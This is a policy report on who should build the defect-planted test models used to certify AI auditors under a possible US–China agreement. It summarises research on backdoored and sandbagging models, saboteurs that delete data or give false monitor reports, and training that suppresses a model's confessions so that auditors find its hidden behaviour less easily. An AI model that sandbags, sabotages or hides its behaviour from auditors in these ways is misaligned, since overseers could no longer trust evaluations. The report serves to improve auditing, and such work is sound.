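# Who should build the test models used to certify international AI auditors

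## What an auditor test needs and who must trust it

An AI auditor is a person or team, with its tools, that examines an AI model and reports whether it has dangerous or undeclared properties. Many people who do this work call themselves evaluators. They usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for, and some assess the developer's safety procedures instead of the model.

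Auditors now mostly examine models for the companies that made them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Under an international agreement on advanced AI, governments would have to rely on auditors too. Before acting on a report about a model trained in another country, a government would want evidence that the auditors, whom it might not have helped choose, can find defects.

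Practitioners give reasons to ask for it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Both are expert judgements, and neither includes a figure for how often auditors overlook a defect.

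A proficiency test is a way to get that figure. Candidates examine items whose true contents only the organiser knows and are scored on what they report. Laboratories routinely take such tests, including those that analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In a test for AI auditors, the items would be models. The organiser would train a harmful or hidden behaviour (a planted defect) into some of these test models, leave others without one (the clean controls), and give candidates the whole set without saying which are which. The answer key is the secret record of which test models have which defects and how to demonstrate each one. Certification is the formal decision, based partly on the scores, that an auditor's findings may count under an agreement.

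No scheme of this kind is known to operate between states, and there appears to be no published work devoted to who should build the test models. Any answer has to draw on auditing experiments, testing schemes in other fields and a good deal of inference.

### Why the defect has to be known

Suppose an auditor spends two weeks on a real model and reports no hidden behaviour. Either the model has none or the auditor failed to find it, and readers of the report cannot tell which. A second auditor does not help much, because if both find nothing, they may have missed the same thing, and if they disagree, there is no known correct answer to check them against.

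An auditor who finds a dangerous behaviour in a real model can often show others how to reproduce it, so they can confirm the finding. But nobody can count the defects the auditor missed, because nobody knows how many the model had. Accidents after release reveal a few of them, but late and unsystematically.

A builder who plants a defect in a model knows from the start what the auditor should find. For example, a builder might train a model to give subtly wrong engineering advice whenever a user mentions a certain dam. The answer key would record the behaviour, the trigger and a prompt that sets it off. The auditor has found the defect if their report describes the wrong advice and shows how to elicit it. If the report clears the model, the auditor has missed the defect, whatever they argue about what the model contains.

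The score measures how well an auditor finds the kinds of defects the builder planted. Applying it to defects that arise by accident in ordinary training assumes that this skill transfers, and a good test needs evidence for that assumption.

### Two errors and three audiences

An auditor can miss a defect that is present or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is absent. A test must count both errors, because an auditor could avoid every miss by condemning all the models, or every false alarm by clearing them all. The test therefore needs clean models as controls. It also needs a rule that a report must describe the defect and demonstrate it. Without that rule, an auditor who guessed would be right, on average, about half of a set split evenly between defective and clean models.

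The number of test models also matters. If an auditor's true miss rate is *p* and the models are independent trials, the chance of finding the defect in all *n* models is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, which is about 26% for ten models and a little under 10% for thirty. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on clean controls, so a test needs dozens of defective models and dozens of clean ones to support tight claims about both error rates.

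The state that sends the auditors fears most that they will miss a defect in a rival's model. A report that wrongly clears the model leaves that state worse off than no report, because it may become less cautious. It will ask whether the defects planted in the test models were hard enough to find, since success on crude defects is very little evidence that the auditors can find subtle ones.

The state whose models are under examination fears false alarms. An unfounded finding could delay a release, damage a national company or serve as a pretext for sanctions. When true defects are rare, even a modest error rate can make most findings wrong. If one model in twenty has the defect in question, an auditor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10% would, out of 200 models, flag nine of the ten defective ones and 19 of the 190 sound ones. About two thirds of its accusations (19 of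 28) would be wrong, so the audited state will want to see the clean controls before it accepts any auditor.

In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would send auditors and host the other's. Each would be tempted to set strict tests for the other side's auditors and lenient ones for its own. A shared pass mark for both errors, fixed before anyone knows the scores, would limit that temptation, but it would not stop a builder from making some models harder than others.

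Third states have few or no auditors of their own in the process and would have to take the results on trust. They worry that the two large powers might collude, for example by agreeing on an easy test that lets both sides' auditors through and both sides' models onto the market. They also worry that a test might favour one bloc's methods, language or suppliers. Low error rates would not reassure them, because they doubt the people who produced the rates. They would want some of their own experts to see how the test was made, or at least to inspect the answer key and the reports once the test is over.

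So the same test has to satisfy three audiences. Hard-to-find defects reassure the sender, plentiful clean controls reassure the host, and outside inspection reassures everyone else. Changing the design to suit one audience can easily make it worse for another. Adding inspectors, for instance, increases the number of people who could leak the answers.

### Four jobs that one body need not hold

Running the test involves several jobs. The division below is inferred from what a test has to do, and no existing scheme for AI auditors follows it.

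| Job | What the holder does | What the holder must know | How the holder could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Makes the test models | Every planted defect | Tips off favoured auditors, or plants defects that only they can find |
| Keeper of the answer key | Stores the record from the start of the test until scoring | The key, or only a sealed copy | Leaks the record or alters it |
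| Referee | Enforces the rules and scores the reports | The key, once the reports are in | Reads vague reports generously or harshly |
| Certifier | Decides whether an auditor's findings may count under the agreement | The scores | Passes or fails auditors for political reasons |

An agreement can reassign three of these jobs without changing who builds the models. Engineers from two rival states could build the models, a neutral office could hold a sealed key, referees from a third country could score the reports, and each government could still decide for itself whom to certify. Another agreement might have a neutral office build all the models and a panel from the rival states score the reports.

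Splitting the jobs removes some opportunities for cheating. A builder who has deposited the answer key with someone else cannot claim, after reading an unwelcome report, that the model contained a different defect. A certifier who sees only scores cannot leak the answers. But whoever trains a defect into a model knows what it is, so the choice of builder must be settled separately, however well an agreement allocates the other jobs.

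### The candidates and the criteria

There are three candidates for building the test models. A neutral international secretariat could do it with its own staff or contractors. Joint teams from rival states could do it, with both sides present throughout. Or each state could build the test models for the other state's auditors (reciprocal testing).

This report compares the possible builders on four criteria. Trust is how far the sender, the host and third states would each accept the scores. Leakage is the risk that answers reach the auditors being tested before or during the test. Cost covers staff, computing power and base models (existing models that a builder trains further to make test models). It matters most at frontier scale, meaning the size and capability of the strongest models at a given time. Payment concerns who provides the money and what influence comes with it, which is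 already contentious for evaluators whose access and contracts depend on the companies they examine.

### The setting in late 2026

Governments and companies have made several commitments to independent evaluation in 2026. As publicly reported, none includes a test of whether the auditors can find a known defect.

The United States and China agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit in May. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments confirmed the dialogue, added a communication channel for AI incidents and set the next round for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S.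 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. His remarks, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), are the closest either government has publicly come to discussing auditing, but exchanging methods falls well short of examining the people who use them. Chinese commentary on the agenda has raised other topics. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the state-media account 玉渊谭天, listed common risk grades, rules for reporting incidents and wider participation by other countries. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

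Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue round, but there is no confirmation that it took place.

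A certification agreement would go well beyond all this. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judged binding agreements between the two countries "probably not possible right now" and recommended that each improve safety at home while sharing approaches to testing. He considers trust between them unrealistic, and unnecessary for such exchanges. That may be true of conversations, in which each side only has to judge how well the other understands a risk. Accepting a foreign auditor's verdict on a particular model requires more assurance, and proficiency tests are one way to provide it without either side having to trust the other's good faith.

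Third states have also expressed views on AI evaluation. The Finnish foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to get the largest AI companies to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expects that an international evaluation framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

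California has gone furthest towards regulating the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading AI companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's account of these measures mentions no proficiency test. The statutes may still allow one, and the registry would be a natural place to record the results.

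On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who qualifies for that role or what independence requires. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. An auditor could meet all of these requirements and still be poor at finding hidden behaviour.

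Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions, according to which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release. An auditor's score on a month-long test would be weak evidence of how well it could audit a model in four days, so an agreement would have to set working conditions for real audits as well as for the test.

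It would also need institutions to fill the four jobs, and neither power has an obvious candidate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the bodies that know how to evaluate models lack the power to decide, and the bodies with that power lack the skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models under voluntary arrangements with their developers and has no authority over their release. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for proliferation risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024. That experience would be valuable to a builder of test models but difficult to share with a foreign one. According to the same paper, Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks.

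## How a model with a planted defect is built and checked

Researchers have been planting defects in language models for some years, and they use the resulting models mainly to compare auditing tools. They call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. A proficiency test would use the same kind of model, but governments would act on the scores, so the builder would have to prove more about each model than researchers usually do in their papers.

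Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment whose method later tests adopted. A "red team" of builders trained the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden aim, and four "blue teams" of auditors, who knew nothing about the training, then investigated it. The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a second AI that rates a chatbot's answers during training. The builders invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot that all 52 were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so the builders could be confident that it was pursuing high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

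Three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four results. In real audits, the training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong. Later experiments also separated builders from auditors and compared reports with a known answer.

### Choosing a base model and a defect

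A builder starts from an existing model, since training one from scratch would cost far more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify its numerical parameters. Any builder could use Llama, but any auditor could also download the original and compare it with the test model. For a test in January 2026, Anthropic used a variant of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much closer to the models an international agreement would cover, but outsiders could not use it without the company's consent.

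The builder then decides what the model should do wrong, and when. AuditBench has 14 such behaviours. One model flatters its users in almost any conversation. Another invents references when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and a third favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. A fourth gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor will come across the flattery by chance, but will see the selective praise only by posing as an Anthropic researcher. So the trigger can affect how hard a defect is to find as much as the behaviour does.

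Most of these behaviours are less serious than the faults that would worry a government. Two other experiments, described below, planted sabotage and the concealment of abilities, which are closer to what auditors would need to find under an agreement.

### Planting it

The usual way to plant a defect is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. The examples can demonstrate the behaviour or describe it, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried both.

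To demonstrate a behaviour, they instructed another model to act it out and collected 3,000 of the resulting conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the test model would behave normally the rest of the time, then trained Llama to reproduce the assistant's side of all 6,000. This method is called transcript distillation.

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated documents that describe a behaviour. In one experiment, 40,000 such documents discussed fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in an imaginary model called PRISM-4. After training on them, Llama showed the behaviour whenever its instructions identified it as PRISM-4, acting on what it had learned about that character.

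Many of the resulting models confessed when simply asked about hidden behaviours, which would make the test very easy. The researchers therefore added a second round of training. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. The researchers trained half of the test models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half on the original confessions as well, as examples of what to avoid, and this half confessed less. The planted behaviours survived both treatments. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives the 56 models.

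### How the builder's choices set the difficulty

Sheshadri and colleagues then built an auditing agent, an AI system based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that questions a test model without human help. They ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run the agent named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With the most successful tool, a helper model wrote many text openings and the test model continued them outside the usual chat format.

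| Test models | Tools | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Chat alone | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Best tool | 58.0% |
| Trained on documents, imitating rewritten answers only | Best tool | 86.6% |
| Trained on documents, with confessions as bad examples | Best tool | 82.6% |
| Trained on documents, imitating rewritten answers only | Average over tools | 51.3% |
| Trained on transcripts, with confessions as bad examples | Average over tools | 22.2% |

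The last two rows have the same behaviours, base model and auditing agent, and differ only in how the builder planted and concealed the defects. With a pass mark of 40%, the agent would on average have passed with one group of models and failed with the other. On the harder group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A builder can therefore raise or lower an auditor's score without changing the list of defects, and a rival state might have a motive to do so. A score is hard to interpret unless the referee and certifier know how the builder made the models.

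The harder models in AuditBench may simply have shown their defects less often. AuditBench does not rule this out, because its builders did not adjust the models until they all misbehaved equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made that adjustment in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. When triggered, nearly all the versions of a given quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of a reference version. Tools that read a model's internal activity still recovered the quirk far more easily from some versions than from others.

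The ranking of the methods also varied by quirk and by tool, although two of the less common methods tended to produce harder models. Szablewski and colleagues used very small models of about a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in larger ones. Even so, a builder probably cannot predict a test model's difficulty from how it was trained. It would be safer to measure the difficulty by trying the models on auditors who are not candidates.

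Difficulty also changes as tools improve. One of the original tools in AuditBench nudges a model's internal activity towards honesty while it answers. On document-trained models, the agent found 35–39% of the hidden behaviours with this tool and 42–44% without it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version found 83–91% in the same models. These newer figures come from the tool's own developers and cover only the easier half of the collection. But because the models had not changed, a pass mark that was hard to reach at the start of the year could have become easy within months.

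AuditBench also can't show how often an agent raises false alarms, which a certification test needs to measure along with missed defects. Every one of its models has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows this before it starts.

### Clean controls and harmless oddities

The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt so far to measure both errors. The paper is by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability in an evaluation. If it can do this undetected, a government may wrongly conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous.

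A red team of three or four people built five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to say which models sandbagged and on which tasks. A referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team had to identify both sandbaggers, accuse none of the three clean models, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

Two numerical rules kept the answer key accurate. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when a secret password appeared in its input. The gain had to be statistically significant, and the password could not contain any help with the task, so the gain proved that the model had the ability and was withholding it. A clean model could score at most 5 points below its unmodified version on any task in the game. Without that limit, nobody could have told whether a model had lost an ability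 or was hiding it.

The second rule was hard to satisfy. Fine-tuning lowered two of the clean models' scores by around ten points on a set of hacking exercises, so the red team had to withdraw those exercises for them. It also withdrew a game of noughts and crosses for two models, because they often ran out of time and scored differently on different computers. Clean controls take engineering work too, so a budget that covers only the defective models will be too small.

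The red team could also add distractors, which are harmless oddities that might look suspicious. One clean model sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Another overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and one of the sandbaggers did the same. The third clean model was a copy of a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size. With these additions, the blue team could not win just by noticing that someone had tampered with a model.

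In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and study their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three clean models and recommending one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for deployment. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer raised the missed sandbagger's scores so sharply that the team caught it, and the team also withdrew its accusation against one clean model. But it lost confidence in its case against the other sandbagger, which it had caught in the first phase, because it ran out of time to try the training on the one task that mattered for that model. A later check showed that this would have raised the model's score by about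 35 points.

An earlier trial game suggests how much the controls contributed to this result. The same red team had made five simpler models, and the clean ones had no distractors. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues conclude that false alarms are much easier to avoid when clean models have no distractors. An international test that omitted distractors would probably overstate how well auditors do on real models, which have many odd behaviors.

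Distractors give the builder another way to influence the score. The red team chose double negatives partly because it had seen them set off one type of lie-detecting tool, and they did so again in the game. A rival state could make the same choice deliberately to discredit the other side's preferred tool. In the sandbagging game, the referee reviewed the clean models and could reject any that showed signs of real malice. An international referee would need at least that much authority, and preferably a say in which distractors are fair.

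The researchers say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often auditors succeed. They also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required it to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each clean model no more than 50%. A certification test could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by scoring the stated probabilities. Under the Brier score, for instance, an auditor who states a probability *p* that a model is defective receives a penalty of (*p* − 1)² if it is defective and *p*² if it is clean. The expected penalty is smallest when *p* matches the auditor's actual belief. An auditor who gave a clean model 90% would receive a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one who gave it 50%.

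### When the clean models are not clean

The sandbagging game used open-weight models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a much stronger model, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They trained three saboteurs that sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working for Anthropic. The two clean controls were the variant itself and a copy trained further on documents derived from a version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

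An automated agent tested the five models as it would before a release, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally takes part in such audits, and who co-wrote the paper, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control.

The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating episodes from the other two, including explicit statements of intent, and had usually flagged them in its summaries of individual transcripts, but its overall assessment of thousands of transcripts omitted them. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A test that certified "the auditor" without specifying the team and its tools would have missed this difference between the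 agent alone and the agent with a researcher, so a certificate should probably cover a particular combination of people and software.

The test was easy in other ways too. The builders had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the models sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audits would catch an overt saboteur.

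The more instructive flaw was that both controls behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases to the public. In one transcript the first control, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. If the auditor had condemned the model based on that transcript, the referee would have had to record a false alarm because the answer key listed the model as clean, even though the finding was real. The auditor avoided this only because he could not find further examples.

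The same flaw distorted the count of saboteurs the agent missed. The two subtler saboteurs were hard to pick out because the controls misbehaved about as much as they did on average. If the controls had behaved like the released Sonnet 4.5, the researchers write, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. So the same agent might have found one saboteur or three, depending on which clean models the builder supplied.

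Better-behaved controls alone would not have solved the problem. All five test models were more erratic than the released one, so an auditor could then have picked out the saboteurs by their erratic behavior without discovering any sabotage. A sound test needs controls that match the defective models in everything but the defect, and both groups should behave about as well as a model that a company would release. Nobody seems to have shown that this is possible when starting from a model as strong as Sonnet 4.5.

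Smaller models offer a partial solution. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes five matched pairs built from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. In one pair, the defective model stops warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions say that nobody reviews its answers, while its partner always gives the warning. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, collecting 100 responses from each model each time, and both models in a pair revealed it at indistinguishable rates. Fine-tuning a small share of each model's parameters on examples of the behaviour still exposed an internal difference, because the defective model learned the behaviour faster. The method has not yet been compared with other auditing methods in a realistic audit.

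Flawed and clean models also have to match in the software through which auditors reach them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an experiment on statistical models that predict patients' outcomes, the researchers checked all 32 models before the audit to confirm that each flawed model answered every query in the same form as its clean counterpart. They also logged the auditor's queries and searched them for attempts to look inside the software instead of testing the model. An international test would need to check error messages and delays in the same way.

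### Proving that the defect is there

Training a model to misbehave does not guarantee that it will. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models in 50 scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour it was trained to show, and another AI graded the responses. All 56 models showed their trained behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Exceeding the original model is a fairly weak standard, and the same people built the models and chose the scenarios.

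Kane and colleagues independently checked the smaller AuditBench models, which have the same behaviours planted in Qwen3-14B. They set two conditions in advance. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the unmodified Qwen model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models met both conditions. The six that failed included the model meant to favour Russian interests and the one meant to flatter.

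The prompts or the grading, which differed from AuditBench's, may have caused some of these failures. The flattery model might also have failed because ordinary chatbots flatter people anyway, which would leave little room for a difference. The check did not cover the larger Llama models, so it does not invalidate the success rates reported for them. But if a certification test had used these 13 models, and the six failures really had no noticeable defect, a perfect auditor would have reported seven defects and scored 54%.

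Outsiders could run this check because AuditBench is public. The models in a certification test would have to stay secret until the test was over, so the agreement would have to limit how many independent checkers see them, whoever builds them.

A test model must also behave properly when nothing triggers the defect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends measuring the behaviour twice, once with the trigger and once on similar prompts without it. If a model misbehaves in both cases, it has a different defect from the one in the answer key, and probably one that is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues kept this leakage low. On unrelated prompts, their directly trained models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1%.

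Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways too. Wang and colleagues found that eleven earlier projects all reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. When they tested 80 published models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, the average conversation score was 86% of the base model's, and the score for the naturalness of the written reasoning was less than half. A different training method restored much of what had been lost. Auditors who spot this kind of damage may recognise a defective model without understanding the defect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes another sign that a model has been fine-tuned.

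The builder should discard badly damaged models rather than use them and correct the scores afterwards. The second half of the work by Wang and colleagues suggests that damage can make an audit either easier or harder. They planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 versions in which the bias was strong enough. For the gender bias, models that had kept more of their conversational quality revealed less about the bias under one of the tools. For a racial bias, models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more. These are only correlations, but if damage does affect audits in both directions, no simple correction will work.

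Finally, the builder has to look for faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did this after building their first set of models and found a serious fault. In about a fifth of 11,060 audit transcripts, the test model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from models trained on confessions as bad examples. The cause was that about 11% of the examples in the training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of an answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a targeted set of prompts fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were errors by the grader.

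A mistake like that could ruin a certification test. If only the defective models had the glitch, candidates could pick them out without any auditing skill. If the clean models had it too, an auditor who reported it would be right, but the fault would be missing from the answer key. The retrained models in AuditBench still had lesser problems, such as inventing facts about themselves and wandering off topic, although the three examined kept about 95% of the base model's ability to follow instructions. Since no model is free of faults, the referee needs a list of the known ones and a rule for handling real findings that are not on it.

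### What a builder should have to prove

No standard yet sets out what a builder must show before a model enters a proficiency test. The experiments above suggest the following requirements for any builder. The parties would negotiate the exact limits before construction starts.

1. The defect appears at an agreed minimum rate when triggered, on prompts that the builder did not use in training, and clearly more often than in the base model.
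2. The defect is rare or absent when nothing triggers it, and the clean controls show it no more often than the base model does.
3. A person who did not build the model can reproduce the defect from the instructions in the answer key.
4. The model does not reveal the defect in response to a simple question, unless the parties have agreed to include some easy cases.
5. The model's general abilities stay within an agreed distance of the base model's. The 5-point limit for clean models in the sandbagging game is a reasonable starting point.
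6. The clean controls have had comparable training and include similar distractors, and in general they behave about as well as the defective models and as models on public release.
7. The format, style and speed of the answers do not separate defective models from clean ones.
8. Someone has searched for unplanted faults, the answer key lists those that remain, and the referee has a rule for scoring an auditor who reports a new one.
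9. The set includes defects planted by more than one method, and auditors who are not candidates have tried it, so that the certifier knows how hard it is with current tools.

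## How test answers leak and how they can be protected

A proficiency test measures skill only if the candidates do not know the answers beforehand. Auditors could learn them in five ways:

- A builder tells auditors from its own side what it has planted.
- Auditors who have examined a model describe it to colleagues who will meet it in a later test.
- Someone publishes test models, and the makers of auditing tools train the tools on them.
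- A builder always works in much the same way, so auditors who know its earlier models can guess what is in the new ones.
- An auditor compares a test model with the public base model it came from and sees what the builder changed.

A builder who tips off a colleague breaks the rules. The other leaks can happen even if everyone behaves honestly, so rules alone will not prevent them.

### Insiders who pass on the answers

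The evidence about insiders comes from other fields, and official US documents describe two cases in some detail.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms' audits of listed companies, and it keeps its choice of audits secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how the firm then hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspecting KPMG and who brought with him the list of audits due for inspection in 2015. KPMG had already locked nearly all the working papers for those audits, so the list was of little use. In March 2016, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion telephoned a former colleague, by then at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients whose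 audits the board planned to inspect. The papers for these audits were still open, and KPMG staff reviewed those of seven banks and proposed revisions.

KPMG's results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how it audited banks' allowances for loan losses, but in 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance and cited two of the audits that KPMG had reviewed as examples of high quality. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work in six.

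An organiser of AI auditor tests could copy those replacement inspections by keeping some unused models in reserve and using them to retest any team whose score looks too good. Waiting for someone to confess would be unwise, because the KPMG leak went on for about two years and ended only after a partner who had received a warning about an inspection began to suspect where the warning came from.

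KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle a case over its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating in its internal exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Some staff had edited the web link to an exam to lower the pass mark, so that they could pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. Both regulators had legal power over everyone they punished. If a builder in one country tipped off auditors from the same country, only their own government could punish them, and that government might have wanted the leak.

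The second case comes from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. In June 2003 its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. The company that employed the guards also helped to plan the tests. Current and former guards told the inspectors about leaks going back to the mid-1980s and said that managers had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees named by witnesses denied taking part.

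Substitution would be easy in a test of AI auditors too. A state could send its best team to the test and a weaker one to the real audits, which is another reason for a certificate to name the people it covers.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012. Government inspectors had written a knowledge test for the guards and wanted someone to check its accuracy. Federal officials at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to do that, so the inspectors sent the test and its answers to the contractor that ran Y-12. They encrypted the email and addressed it to "trusted agents". The contractor forwarded it to a manager in the guard force, who passed it on, and within days captains and lieutenants were handing it out as a study aid. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle. The guards' supervisors said they had not noticed that it was a test. The Department of Energy Office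 of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) did not find that explanation credible.

Test models for AI auditors also need independent checks, and the specialists who can do this are likely to have colleagues among the candidates. It would be safer if they worked on the builder's premises and took nothing away. The Y-12 inspectors took some similar precautions afterwards, reviewing at least one test in person and using email that recipients could not forward.

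### TrojAI

TrojAI, a US research programme, did not give competitors the secret models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020 to develop software that detects trojans, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories built the models and ran the tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 models, about half with trojans, in 24 rounds on detecting trojans and two on removing them.

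For a typical detection round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set so teams could develop detectors, and kept the test set and the holdout set on its own machines. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. A team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine without a network connection, then returned the score and relevant logs. The organisers had considered sending the test models to the teams, but the teams could then have studied them by hand and learned how the trojans behaved.

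Scores leak information too. Suppose a referee reports only how many of 20 verdicts are right. A team could call all 20 models clean, then change one verdict at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 20 submissions, the team would know the whole answer key. TrojAI accepted a submission roughly every 12 hours, so this would have taken about ten days.

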